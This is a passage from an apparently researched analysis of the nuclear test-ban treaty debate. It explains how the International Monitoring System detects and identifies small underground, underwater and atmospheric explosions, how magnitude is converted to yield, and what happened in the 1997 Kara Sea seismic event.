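Views within the administration differed on how easily a state could cheat. Larry Turnbull, the chief scientist of the intelligence community's arms control staff, said in a 1998 speech that many countries could plausibly muffle a test in a cavity. Trent Lott quoted the speech to argue against the treaty, and no senator challenged it. Sykes called the claim false for tests of a few kilotons or more.

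Government scientists had also disagreed over the seismic event of August 1997, which the CIA at first took for a probable Russian test. Sykes reconstructed the error from press reports and public seismic data. The United States first located the event with only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and somebody entered the position of an old nuclear test as the event's location. Within hours, the treaty's data centre placed it well out to sea. In the following weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake. Harold Smith, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, said that he and other Pentagon scientists believed the CIA's first report was wrong. Two months after the event, however, a National Security Council official still called its origin ambiguous.

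Sykes thought the episode showed that the instruments were better than the officials who used their data. It is also a warning about how governments reach conclusions, since the State Department had summoned the Russian ambassador to complain about what was a harmless earthquake. A small, ambiguous explosion would probably cause more trouble. Sykes wanted the intelligence agencies to describe in detail how particular countries might cheat, say which yields would matter in each case, and submit the results to independent review.

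### The reviews of 2001, 2002 and 2012

After the vote Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to discuss the treaty with senators and recommend next steps. His report, published in January 2001 in the last weeks of Clinton's presidency, covered verification, the stockpile, the spread of nuclear weapons and the treaty's unlimited duration. It concluded that the United States would be safer if it ratified the treaty. Shalikashvili recommended more effort on monitoring and a joint review of the treaty by the Senate and the administration every ten years, with the president ready to withdraw if grave doubts remained. He already supported the treaty when he took on the task. Clinton (1999), in *Remarks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, thanked him for speaking at a White House event in support of it a week before the vote.

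The National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the government, published a more technical review in 2002. Its committee had to assess whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, how well monitoring could detect tests, and what other countries could gain from tests that escaped detection. John Holdren of Harvard University chaired the committee, whose members included the seismologist Paul Richards, Garwin, and former directors of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. The committee judged that a state could not confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons once the IMS was fully working. It also concluded that the worst outcome of secret testing under the ban would threaten the United States less than the worst outcome without a ban.

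The Academies returned to these questions in a 2012 report from a committee led by the physicist Ellen Williams. Vice President Biden's office and the White House science office, headed by Holdren, had requested the update. Both men had been prominent in the earlier debate. Garwin served on the committee again, along with Bruce Tarter, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded American strategic nuclear forces.

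Monitoring improved considerably in the decade between the two reports. Much of the IMS had not yet been built in 2002, but by 2012 most of its stations were running. Seismologists had become better at using waves recorded fairly close to an explosion, and instruments could detect smaller traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that may leak from an underground test. The North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009 had given analysts real explosions to study. The 2012 committee concluded that the United States could monitor testing better than before, and that it would not need to resume its own tests in response to any weapons a state might develop through undetected ones.

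These conclusions support the treaty's defenders on tests of a kiloton or more. Neither committee said that monitoring could verify a ban down to zero yield, so a senator who required that would have no reason to change his vote. The CTBTO does not claim it today either. It says it can start to identify a possible nuclear test at roughly 500 tons, half the one kiloton that the planners aimed for, if nobody has tried to muffle the explosion.

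### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that some very small tests can escape detection. Beyond their different views of how much risk the country should take, they disagree on four points of fact:

1. **How small an explosion the networks can detect.** Kyl put the limit at about one kiloton, while supporters say that monitoring reaches well below this at the test sites that matter most.
2. **Whether analysts can tell what a small event was.** Opponents expect weak signals to leave room for denial, while supporters think that several kinds of evidence together will usually settle the question.
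3. **Whether a state could hide a larger test.** Lott said that decoupling could make 70 kilotons look like one. Sykes and the seismological societies thought that hiding even a few kilotons would be difficult and risky.
4. **What a state could gain from tests that escape detection.** Opponents believe that even very small tests can help a weapons programme, and supporters believe that the gains are too slight to threaten the United States.

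## How small an explosion the networks can detect

Published figures for the smallest underground explosion that the IMS can detect range from 10 tons to one kiloton. They differ mainly because they apply to different regions and kinds of rock, and because some refer to detecting an event and others to identifying it. Comparing them requires working out how strong the seismic waves must be for the network to record them, and then converting that strength into a yield.

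### The signal at one station

Wind, traffic, machinery and distant storms constantly shake the ground slightly, and seismometers record this noise. The waves from a small explosion are useful only if they stand out from it. To find them, the data centre's software compares the average ground motion over a short window with the average over a longer one. It declares a detection when the ratio of the two (STA/LTA, for short-term average over long-term average) reaches a preset value, as the seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. The method works on signals of any shape, but it ignores details that might help show where a signal came from.

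A station in Norway recorded China's nuclear test at Lop Nor on 7 October 1994 from more than 5,000 kilometres away. The explosion had a magnitude between 5.7 and 5.9, and its signal was 1,231 times as strong as the noise, according to *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994) by NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests. NORSAR estimated that the same station would detect an event about 2.5 magnitude units smaller, or magnitude 3.2 to 3.4. The waves from such an event would be about 300 times weaker but still about four times as strong as the noise.

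The ratio was only 538 in June of the same year, when China set off an explosion of almost the same size at the same site, because the noise at the station was more than twice as strong. The June explosion happened during Norwegian working hours and in the snowmelt season, while the October one happened before dawn. Another Norwegian station did better in June than in October. Doubling the noise raises a station's threshold by about 0.3 magnitude units, so any single figure for a threshold is an average over seasons and times of day.

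Distance also affects detection, but the signal does not weaken in proportion to it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) explains that waves passing through the deep interior lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres. A country can therefore monitor a large neighbour from outside that neighbour's borders. Regional waves, which travel at shallow depths, are usually stronger within about 1,200 kilometres of the source, but local geology distorts them and makes them harder to interpret.

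Regional waves can make small explosions much easier to detect. Western seismologists had used distant stations to document most of the roughly 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. When archives of regional recordings became available after the Soviet Union broke up, researchers found 26 more explosions there, most of them smaller than a kiloton.

A station can also lower its threshold by using many sensors. An array typically has between 5 and 30, spread over several square kilometres. A wave from a distant explosion reaches the sensors in a predictable order, so software can align the recordings and add them. With N sensors, the signal becomes N times as large. The noise differs from sensor to sensor and partly cancels, so it grows only by about √N. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by roughly √N, which is a factor of 4 for 16 sensors,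 or 0.6 magnitude units. Kitov notes that the gain is smaller in practice, partly because the signals never line up perfectly. The order of arrival also shows accurately which direction the wave came from (CTBTO, 2022).

### From one station to a network

One station can rarely locate an event, so a network's threshold depends on how many stations must detect the same event. In the test network that preceded the IMS, an event entered the reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations had recorded its P waves, the fastest seismic waves (NORSAR, 1995). Two stations are enough for today's first automatic list, but published thresholds generally assume three. The alleged Chinese test of June 2020 does not meet the three-station standard, because only one station recorded the signal, according to a NORSAR seismologist quoted in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese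 nuclear test* (2026).

Detection thresholds are usually set at a 90 per cent probability of detection. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines its threshold as the magnitude at which the network has a 90 per cent chance of recording an event at enough stations to estimate its location. The network would therefore miss about one in ten events of that magnitude, and a larger share of smaller ones.

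The detection threshold depends considerably on how many stations are within range. If only three are close enough and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of recording an event, all three will record it 73 per cent of the time. With five stations in range, each needs only a 75 per cent chance for at least three to record the event about 90 per cent of the time. The threshold is lower in regions that have many quiet stations nearby or rock that transmits waves well. Seismic coverage is poorest in the southern oceans because they have few stations.

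A global map prepared by NORSAR shows the smallest event that three stations would detect with 90 per cent probability in late 2007, when 38 primary stations were sending data (NORSAR (2009) describes the calculation). From this map and operational experience, the National Research Council put the threshold at magnitude 3.8 worldwide and 3.4 in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. Gaebler and Ceranna, in *Detection capability of the IMS seismic network in 2013*, used the noise measured at each station and calculated how much a wave weakens on its way there. They put the global threshold for the primary stations at about 4.0, which differs little from the Council's figure for estimates of this kind.

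The maps show thresholds under ordinary conditions. According to NORSAR (1997), thresholds rise mainly when stations fail or when waves from a large event drown out weaker ones. NORSAR (2002) calculated that one large earthquake raised the threshold by more than one magnitude unit across South America and adjacent areas, and by almost two near its epicentre. The waves then spread and disturbed detection in other regions, though less severely.

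The network could also lower its threshold cheaply by using its auxiliary stations to find new events, which it does not yet do. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that a continuous search of the auxiliary data would let the network detect events about a quarter of a magnitude unit smaller across Eurasia and North Africa, and half a unit smaller in places such as Iran. This would create more work, because the number of earthquakes rises about tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. The prototype data centre already left 40 per cent or more of each day's detections unmatched to any event, mostly because the events were too small for three stations to record.

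### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with formulas based on past tests whose yields they know. For hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan, at Lop Nor and in northern India, both Academies reviews use

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The 2002 review credits the relation to a study of Soviet tests in Kazakhstan by Frode Ringdal and colleagues. For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. For 500 tons the logarithm is about −0.3, which gives 4.2. Each tenfold cut in yield lowers the magnitude by 0.75, so 100 tons corresponds to 3.7 and 10 tons to 2.95.

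The first number in the formula depends mainly on how well the region transmits P waves. It is 4.05 in Nevada, where the waves weaken more, and about 4.3 at Novaya Zemlya. The National Research Council considers the Kazakh value right for North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China, and the Nevada value right for Iran and much of Turkey. The same magnitude therefore implies a yield about three times as large in Iran as in North Korea.

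The second number, the slope, is 0.75 because testers bury larger devices deeper, where a smaller share of the energy turns into seismic waves. This reasoning does not apply to very small explosions, because a tester is unlikely to bury them at correspondingly shallow depths. The slope is 1.0 for explosions at the same depth, and the 2012 review uses that value below magnitude 4.

According to the National Academy of Sciences, an explosion in soft rock may need 10 or more times the yield to produce the same magnitude as one in hard rock. In water or wet clay, a tenth of the hard-rock yield or less is enough. The table applies the formulas to four yields. Its last column assumes that soft ground reduces an explosion's apparent yield to a tenth of its true yield.

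| Yield | Hard rock, Kazakhstan or Lop Nor | The same, with a slope of 1.0 | Hard rock, Nevada | Soft ground, Kazakhstan or Lop Nor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 4.45 | 4.05 | 3.7 |
| 500 tons | 4.2 | 4.15 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 tons | 3.7 | 3.45 | 3.3 | 2.95 |
| 10 tons | 2.95 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 2.2 |

In soft ground, then, a full kiloton produces no larger a signal than 100 tons in hard rock.

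The formula is fairly accurate for explosions of a kiloton or more in hard rock at a well-studied site. After correction for the region, magnitudes for explosions in hard rock, salt or wet rock agree to within about 0.1 units, equivalent to an error of about a third in yield. The choice of slope matters more for smaller explosions. In the 2002 review's comparison, magnitude 3.5 could correspond to 55 or 125 tons depending on the slope, and magnitude 2.5 to 3 or 13 tons. Most of the data behind the slope of 0.75 come from tests above a kiloton, so estimates of a few tens of tons are extrapolations and could be wrong by a factor of several.

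### Why the published figures differ

The most prominent recent figure comes from CTBTO (2026), which said on 6 February that the IMS could detect nuclear test explosions of about 500 tons or more. The table lists this with the other figures in circulation. All of these figures apply only if the tester has not tried to muffle the explosion.

| Figure | Where it applies | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
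| 1 kiloton | Worldwide | The planners' aim for the IMS |
| About 500 tons | Worldwide | Detection in some CTBTO statements, identification in another |
| 220 to 560 tons (magnitude 3.8) | Worldwide | Detection, National Research Council |
| 90 to 220 tons (magnitude 3.4) | Europe, Asia, North Africa | Detection, National Research Council |
| 100 tons | Europe, Asia, North Africa, North America | Detection, and identification as an explosion, National Academy of Sciences |
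| 10 tons or less | Novaya Zemlya and some other sites | Detection, and identification as an explosion, National Academy of Sciences |
| About 250 to 350 tons (magnitude 4.0) | The region around Lop Nor | Completeness of the routine bulletin, Kitov |

The one-kiloton figure is the oldest, and according to the National Academy of Sciences, the IMS planners never made it a formal requirement. During most of the planning, their experience came almost entirely from distant stations. They placed the IMS stations close enough together to record regional waves as well, but it became clear only later how far below one kiloton the network could detect explosions using these waves.

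The 100-ton figure from 2002 was a projection for a complete and fully working network. The threshold for detection alone was lower, at 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. The committee thought analysts could reliably recognise 100-ton events as explosions, because regional waves often let them identify events about as small as the smallest they can locate. Recognising an explosion does not show that it was nuclear, and the committee said that showing this for tests below a few kilotons might take an on-site inspection unless radioactive material escaped.

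At Novaya Zemlya the threshold is much lower because very sensitive stations are nearby and earthquakes are rare. NORSAR also developed a method there called threshold monitoring. Software combines the recordings from several stations, allowing for the time a wave from the test site would take to reach each one, instead of waiting for three separate detections. It calculates the largest event that could have happened at the site at any given moment without showing in the data. This limit was below magnitude 2.5 most of the time and close to 2 on quiet days, which implies less than 10 tons. On other days, earthquakes elsewhere in the region pushed it above 2.5. The method can rule out explosions above the limit, but it cannot confirm that a smaller one took place.

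India announced that it had carried out two nuclear tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, two days after a larger one at the same site. Stations that had recorded strong signals on 11 May recorded nothing on 13 May. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that any signals on 13 May must have been at least 500 times weaker than those on 11 May. So either the tests were extremely small or they did not happen as announced.

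The National Research Council's thresholds are higher than those projected in 2002, but they are based on a network that was already running, with about a quarter of its primary stations still missing. Completing the network would lower the threshold by 0.1 or 0.2 units in Asia and much of Africa. Each range in the table reflects the difference between regions that transmit waves well and those that transmit them poorly.

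CTBTO spoke of detecting 500-ton explosions on 6 February, but of identifying them on 17 February. In August, Floyd (2026) wrote in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the system "can detect" an explosion of that size. None of the three statements gives a probability or a number of stations.

Either meaning fits the other evidence. As a worldwide detection threshold, 500 tons is close to the 560 tons that the 2012 review calculated for regions of poor transmission. As an identification threshold for regions with better coverage, it fits a rule of thumb that analysts using distant stations need a signal about half a magnitude unit larger to identify an event than to detect it. Adding half a unit to the magnitude for 100 tons gives 4.2, the magnitude for 500 tons. But 500 tons cannot be the smallest explosion the IMS can detect, because the network detected the two much smaller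 events of June 2020. The wording about identification is therefore more accurate.

Kitov's result is harder to reconcile with the 2012 review, which put the detection threshold for Asia at magnitude 3.4. He counted the more than 5,000 events the Reviewed Event Bulletin lists for a wide area around Lop Nor between 2003 and 2025. The number of earthquakes normally rises at a steady rate as magnitude falls. The bulletin's count follows this pattern only down to about magnitude 4.0 and then falls increasingly short of it, so the bulletin must leave out many smaller events.

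The gap is partly due to the difference between a complete list and a 90 per cent chance of detection, and partly to the early years in Kitov's data, when much of the network did not yet exist. But the 2012 map shows what the stations should record, while Kitov counted the events that reached the bulletin after software had sorted the signals and analysts had reviewed them, and events can be lost during that processing. In earlier experiments that Kitov describes, analysts found 50 to 70 per cent more events in the same data, all of which met the bulletin's criteria. His value of 4.0 is a rough estimate for a large region, but it is a warning that the routine bulletin does not contain everything the network records.

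These figures strengthen the case of the treaty's supporters on the narrow question of detection. For an unmuffled explosion in hard rock, Kyl's one-kiloton limit is about two times too high in the worst-covered regions and at least 10 times too high across much of Europe and Asia. The United States can detect even smaller explosions with its own stations. The National Research Council puts the threshold at about 20 tons for countries of concern to Washington when they are monitored from within 1,600 kilometres, and at about 5 tons for test sites. These thresholds are still far above zero, and the hydronuclear tests that Kyl described can be more than 5,000 times smaller than a 10-ton explosion.

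### Searching for repeats of past events

Analysts can detect smaller events if they know what the signal should look like. Two events at nearly the same place produce similar signals at a station because their waves travel through nearly the same rock. In waveform correlation, software uses the recording of a past event as a template and measures how closely each stretch of the continuous data matches it. This can reveal a similar signal that is too weak to trigger the ordinary STA/LTA detector.

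Kitov writes that the method can lower the detection threshold by an order of magnitude. In an ideal test, with artificial random noise and a template identical to the signal, it finds a signal with about a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Kitov applied it to IMS data for 21 to 23 June 2020 from the region around Lop Nor, using 76 past events as templates. The software listed 30 events, while the routine bulletin listed one. Two-thirds of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, so he suspected that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. No analyst had reviewed the list, so some entries may not be real events.

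The main limit of this method is that it needs a suitable template, a good recording of a past event near the new one. The two events must lie within several kilometres of each other if the station is fairly close, or within tens of kilometres if it is far away. The method would therefore largely miss a test at a new place where no earthquake or blast has left a good recording. It works best at established test sites and in active mining areas.

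Unlike artificial noise, real noise also contains waves from other earthquakes, which can resemble the template, and the region around Lop Nor has many earthquakes. After a very large one, the aftershocks produce so many similar signals at once that software has trouble telling them apart. Kitov set his detectors to allow about one detection a minute at each station, then kept only those that fitted a common source at several stations. A looser setting would catch weaker events but also produce more false ones. Even a good match shows only that something happened near the earlier event. His search found the one event in the bulletin, for example, but placed it relatively far from the bulletin's location.

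### Explosions in the sea and in the air

The IMS can detect much smaller explosions in the sea than underground. Sound travels through the deep ocean in a layer where its speed is lowest, because waves that leave the layer bend back into it. The sound therefore spreads sideways and loses little energy to the surface or the seabed. The National Academy of Sciences says that instruments thousands of kilometres away readily detect explosions of only a few kilograms in most deep oceans, so the treaty's hydroacoustic network needs only 11 stations.

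The threshold is higher near land. Islands and continents can block the sound, shallow water may keep it from entering the channel, and the channel may not exist in cold polar seas. Seismic stations help in these places because an explosion in water passes its energy efficiently into the seabed. The National Research Council puts the combined threshold below one ton in most of the open ocean and at about 10 tons in coastal and inland waters. Growing noise from ships could raise the threshold. In the north-east Pacific, noise at the relevant frequencies rose by 10 to 12 decibels over 40 years, more than tripling in amplitude.

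The network was tested in shallow water in August 2000, when two explosions sank the Russian submarine Kursk in about 100 metres of water in the Barents Sea. The second explosion had a magnitude of about 3.5. In hard rock, that magnitude would suggest a yield of about 100 tons, but in water it took only a few tons. Several IMS stations recorded the explosion clearly. By correlating the signals, seismologists also found the first explosion, which was about a hundred times smaller. The network would therefore very likely record a test on a barge, as Kyl imagined, although the record might not show who was responsible.

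To detect explosions in the air, the IMS relies on infrasound, low-pitched sound waves that can travel long distances because the air absorbs little of their energy. Wind and temperature change the waves' path and speed, and the changing speed makes it hard to calculate where they came from. Stations detect them best around January and July, when winds high in the atmosphere are strong and steady. Wind at ground level creates noise at the sensors.

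For these reasons the infrasound threshold is high and uneven. The 2002 review projected that two stations would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an explosion of less than a kiloton anywhere in the world, and one of less than 500 tons on the northern continents. Experience reported in 2012 was more mixed. With 42 of the planned 60 stations, the network could detect one kiloton over 80 per cent of the Earth's surface, and the National Research Council expected 90 to 95 per cent from the full network. The network could detect tens of tons where stations were well placed, as in parts of the northern hemisphere. The data centre sometimes had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms. A small test in the open air would still be hard to hide because it would also release radioactive debris, which IMS stations can detect in much smaller amounts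 once the wind carries it to them.

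## Telling a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a chemical blast

A network sensitive enough to record small explosions also records many earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts looking for 100-ton explosions have to sort through roughly 6 to 10 times as many earthquakes as they would for one-kiloton explosions. For 10-ton explosions, the factor is 30 to 100. The network also records mine and quarry blasts, most of them small.

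With so many harmless events, even a very good test for explosions raises false alarms. If a hypothetical network recorded 10,000 earthquakes a year and its software misclassified one in 1,000 of them as an explosion, analysts would have ten false alarms to resolve. If the detection threshold fell by one magnitude unit, the network would record 100,000 earthquakes and analysts would have 100 false alarms, probably more because weak signals are harder to classify.

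### Location and depth

Many earthquakes are too deep to be explosions. The deepest borehole ever drilled reaches about 12 kilometres, and nuclear tests have been far shallower, so an event reliably located at a depth of 15 kilometres cannot be an explosion.

Distant stations are best for measuring the depth of a source. The P wave that leaves the source downwards arrives first, followed by an echo of the wave that went up and bounced off the surface. For an earthquake 20 kilometres down, the echo comes about six seconds later. For an explosion a few hundred metres down, the delay is a fraction of a second and the two signals overlap. The method can therefore identify a deep event as an earthquake, but it can't distinguish a shallow earthquake from an explosion. It also requires an echo strong enough to stand out from the noise thousands of kilometres away.

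A magnitude 4.3 event near the Novaya Zemlya test site on 1 August 1986 was large enough for distant stations to record. Attempts to identify it from short-period recordings at regional stations had failed. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, used P waves from the distant stations and found a depth of 24 kilometres. Distant stations may record nothing from a magnitude 3.5 event, as a later one in the same region showed.

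Analysts can locate an event from much weaker signals than they need to determine its depth, but location helps rule out a nuclear test only if the event lies somewhere a tester would not go. Richards and Kim (1997) point out in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that an earthquake of magnitude 4 struck the American test site in Nevada on 12 September 1997. To identify an event like that, analysts need to examine its seismic waves.

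### Surface waves and body waves

An underground explosion starts in a small volume of rock and is over in a fraction of a second. An earthquake of the same body-wave magnitude (mb) usually involves slip over a larger area and a longer time, so it puts more energy into slow waves that travel along the Earth's surface. Seismologists measure these waves on a separate scale, surface-wave magnitude (Ms). An explosion's Ms is typically about one unit lower than that of an earthquake with the same mb.

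This comparison, written Ms:mb, has been the standard test for large events. A deep earthquake can look like an explosion on this test, because deep sources make weak surface waves, but its depth rules out an explosion. The comparison becomes unreliable at around magnitude 4, or about 250 to 350 tons in hard rock at Lop Nor, because the surface waves from small events disappear into the noise. Below that, surface waves may be missing because the event was an explosion or merely because it was small. Analysts can still calculate the largest surface wave that the noise could have hidden. If an earthquake of the same magnitude would have made a larger one, the missing surface waves are evidence of an explosion.

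### P waves and S waves

Analysts can also compare two types of seismic wave recorded at closer stations. An explosion pushes outwards and mainly produces compressional (P) waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the direction of travel. A slipping fault produces relatively more shear (S) waves, in which the ground moves sideways. Explosions produce some S waves too, partly because P waves convert into them at boundaries in the rock, so the test uses the ratio of the two types rather than the mere presence of S waves.

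At regional distances, uneven rock makes the strength of both waves vary a lot. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, a 2017 analysis of North Korean explosions, explains that no magnitude scale is reliable enough at these distances to tell the two kinds of event apart. Analysts therefore compare P with S at each frequency separately. High frequencies work best, but they fade with distance. The ARCES array in northern Norway, about 1,100 kilometres from Novaya Zemlya, records waves from there at frequencies well above 10 hertz. At the NORSAR array in southern Norway, about twice as far away, hardly any S-wave energy remains above 4 hertz.

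The limit of this test therefore depends more on the nearest good station than on the size of the event. Richards and Kim, seismologists at Columbia University, thought the Russian test site could be monitored down to magnitude 3 (about 50 tons for an unmuffled explosion) or lower.

Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999), in *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, called the P/S test "currently unproven". They examined recordings of one 1977 nuclear explosion from across the NORSAR array, whose sensors lie up to 100 kilometres apart. Between 1 and 3 hertz, the P/S ratio varied by about a factor of ten between sensors. Larger explosions at Novaya Zemlya also had higher ratios than smaller ones, so a small explosion could look like an earthquake when compared with the large tests in the archive. At 3 to 5 hertz the scatter was smaller, but the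 ratios for an explosion and an earthquake on the Kola Peninsula still differed only slightly.

The critics' objection is strongest for low frequencies and single stations. They themselves cite work on Central Asia in which the method worked well at frequencies above 4 hertz and poorly below. Supporters of the method also need recordings of known earthquakes and known explosions from the same area, made at the same station. Few such pairs exist for most places where a state might test in secret.

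### The mechanism of the source

The first motion from an explosion is a push away from the source at every station, while a slipping fault first produces a push in some directions and a pull in others. With enough good recordings, seismologists can calculate the forces at the source that would have produced them, called a moment tensor. They divide it into a part that changes the volume of the rock, as an explosion does, and parts that do not, such as the "double couple", two opposing pairs of forces that represent slip on a fault.

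A magnitude 4.8 earthquake near China's Lop Nor test site on 27 February 2022 shows how well these methods work on an event of that size. An explosion of the same magnitude in hard rock would have a yield of about three kilotons. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) located the event together with past nuclear tests whose positions are well known, and placed it about 25 kilometres north-west of the test tunnels. It estimated the depth at 20 to 25 kilometres, and echoes recorded in Alaska supported that estimate. The moment tensor showed almost no change in volume, was 72 per cent double couple, and matched a reverse fault, in which one block of rock moves up over another. The waveforms also resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

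Each of these findings alone makes an explosion unlikely, and the depth rules it out. But the analysis needed clear signals from many directions. The signals were weaker in China, Europe and Australia than in central Asia and Alaska, probably because a fault radiates more energy in some directions. For events below about magnitude 4, analysts seldom have enough clear recordings to reconstruct the mechanism unless several stations are nearby.

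### Chemical blasts

None of these tests separates a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same energy, fired all at once at the same depth, because both push on the rock in nearly the same way. Mining companies usually fire a row of charges a fraction of a second apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the signal. But mining blasts vary a lot. Ringdal and Kremenetskaya compared two at Vorkuta, in the Russian Arctic, and found P/S ratios so different that the ratios of three unexplained events from the region fell between them.

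An explosion at a test site can also be chemical. The Soviet Union set off 974 tons of chemical explosives at Novaya Zemlya in 1987, and the event had a magnitude of only 3.2. The treaty calls for voluntary reports of any single chemical explosion of 300 tons or more, in advance if possible, so that other states do not mistake it for a nuclear test.

### The Kara Sea event of 1997

Analysts applied most of these methods to a weak signal in August 1997, when American intelligence briefly took a seismic event near Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site for a nuclear test. There was already reason for suspicion, because satellite images had shown unusual activity at the site and Russia had carried out what it called a subcritical experiment there on 14 August. Seismometers recorded the event two days later, at 02:11 GMT. According to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear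 Testing Activities, 1990-2000*, the signal was consistent with an explosion of 0.1 to 1 kiloton. That could have been a scaled-down test of a primary, the fission stage that sets off a thermonuclear weapon.

ARCES, the nearest station of the planned IMS, was under repair that day, and only three primary stations detected the event. Even so, software at the prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, placed it in the Kara Sea about an hour after it happened. Ringdal and colleagues (1997) report in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* that this automatic location was only a few tens of kilometres from their eventual best estimate. They add that early analysis at the centre had allowed for a location on land and found the signals explosion-like, which helps to explain the alarm.

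Seismologists in Norway and Russia then worked independently with data from extra stations in Finland and on the Kola Peninsula, and soon agreed that the event lay under the sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site. A recording from Kevo, a station in northern Finland outside the IMS, provides a simple check. P waves cross this region at about 8 kilometres a second and S waves at about 4.6, so the gap between their arrivals grows by a second for every 10 or 11 kilometres they travel. At Kevo, the gap was about eight seconds longer for this event than for a 1990 nuclear test at the Russian site, so the event was more than 80 kilometres farther from the station.

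The event's location disproved the accusation that Russia had set off a device at its test site, but it did not prove that the event was an earthquake. Ringdal and colleagues found no surface waves, so they could not apply the Ms:mb test, and the data were not enough to determine the depth. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, still asked whether the event might have been an underwater explosion.

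Richards and Kim thought the case for an earthquake was straightforward. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and a nuclear test would have required a large drilling operation or left traces in the water or air. The P/S ratio at Kevo was low, as expected for an earthquake, and the waveforms resembled those of the 1986 earthquake. A smaller event followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but those of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. In *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, Hartse (1998) compared the event with past earthquakes and explosions at frequencies above 4 hertz and also found that it clearly belonged with the earthquakes.

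The aftershock became the most persuasive evidence, but the monitoring network nearly missed it. It was about 15 times weaker than the main event, and only one IMS station, on Spitsbergen, detected it, after an analyst searched the recording by eye. Much clearer recordings became available weeks later from Amderma, a Russian station outside the IMS, about 325 kilometres from the event.

Gibbons and Ringdal (2005), in *Detecting the aftershock of the 16 August 1997 Kara Sea event*, later used the main event's signal as a template to find the aftershock in noisy data from NORSAR, about 2,300 kilometres away. The signals from the two events arrived 14,890.9 seconds apart at all three stations. If the aftershock had happened in a different place from the main event, the intervals would have differed because its waves would have taken more or less time to reach each station.

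Officials took much longer to accept the result than seismologists did to reach it:

| Date in 1997 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 August | Software places the event in the Kara Sea |
| Late August | Spokesmen for the State and Defense departments speak of "explosive characteristics" |
| By 19 September | A US Air Force study calls it most likely a small earthquake |
| Late September | Other American officials still call it unresolved |
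| 20 October | Sykes describes a strong consensus among seismologists in four countries that it was an earthquake |
| 4 November | The CIA says that it was almost certainly not nuclear |

The date of the Air Force study comes from Nilsen (1997), who wrote for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. Russia had said from the start that the event was natural, but its spokesman weakened the denial by giving a magnitude of only 1 to 2 (Bellona, 1997).

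The CIA issued its statement 80 days after the event, based on a review by four outside experts, including Drell and the seismologist Eugene Herrin. According to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), the panel would not say whether the event was an earthquake or some other explosion. Sykes found this needlessly cautious, because a chemical explosion in the sea would have produced a large peak at certain frequencies, and the recordings showed none.

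Some specialists shared the panel's caution, including Ringdal and Kremenetskaya, who still considered the cause unresolved in 1999. They noted that the main event had begun almost exactly on the minute, as a planned blast might. This is a weak clue, because about one earthquake in 30 begins within a second of the minute by chance, and the aftershock did not follow the pattern. Kremenetskaya's doubts are more credible because she worked at a Russian institute, and the Russian government had good reason to want the event called an earthquake. By 2005 Ringdal and Gibbons described an offshore earthquake as the generally accepted conclusion.

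Both sides of the treaty debate could use this history. Richards and Kim saw proof of an excellent ability to monitor the Russian site, while the CIA's panel said that the August events "demonstrate the difficulty of accurately identifying and assessing weapons experiments". These judgments partly concerned different events. Seismology worked well for the Kara Sea event, but the experiment on 14 August produced no detectable seismic waves, so seismic data could show only that any nuclear yield had been very small. The Kara Sea event was easy to rule out as a nuclear test mainly because it was in the sea. If the same signal had come from beneath the test site, analysts would have had to rely on a disputed P/S ratio and an aftershock that one IMS station barely recorded.

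### Radioactive xenon

Only radioactive material can settle whether an explosion was nuclear. Rock traps most of the particles from an underground test, but noble gases escape more easily because they hardly react with anything. Xenon is the most useful of these, since fission produces a lot of it and four of its radioactive forms last long enough to reach a station but not so long that they build up in the air for years.

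The table gives each isotope's half-life (the time in which half of its atoms decay) and the share that remains later. It includes argon-37, which inspectors would look for at a suspected site. The xenon figures leave out the atoms that decaying iodine adds in the first days.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 days | After 14 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% | Practically none | Practically none |
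| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 39% | 1% | Practically none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 67% | 16% | 0.04% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 84% | 44% | 3% |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 94% | 76% | 30% |

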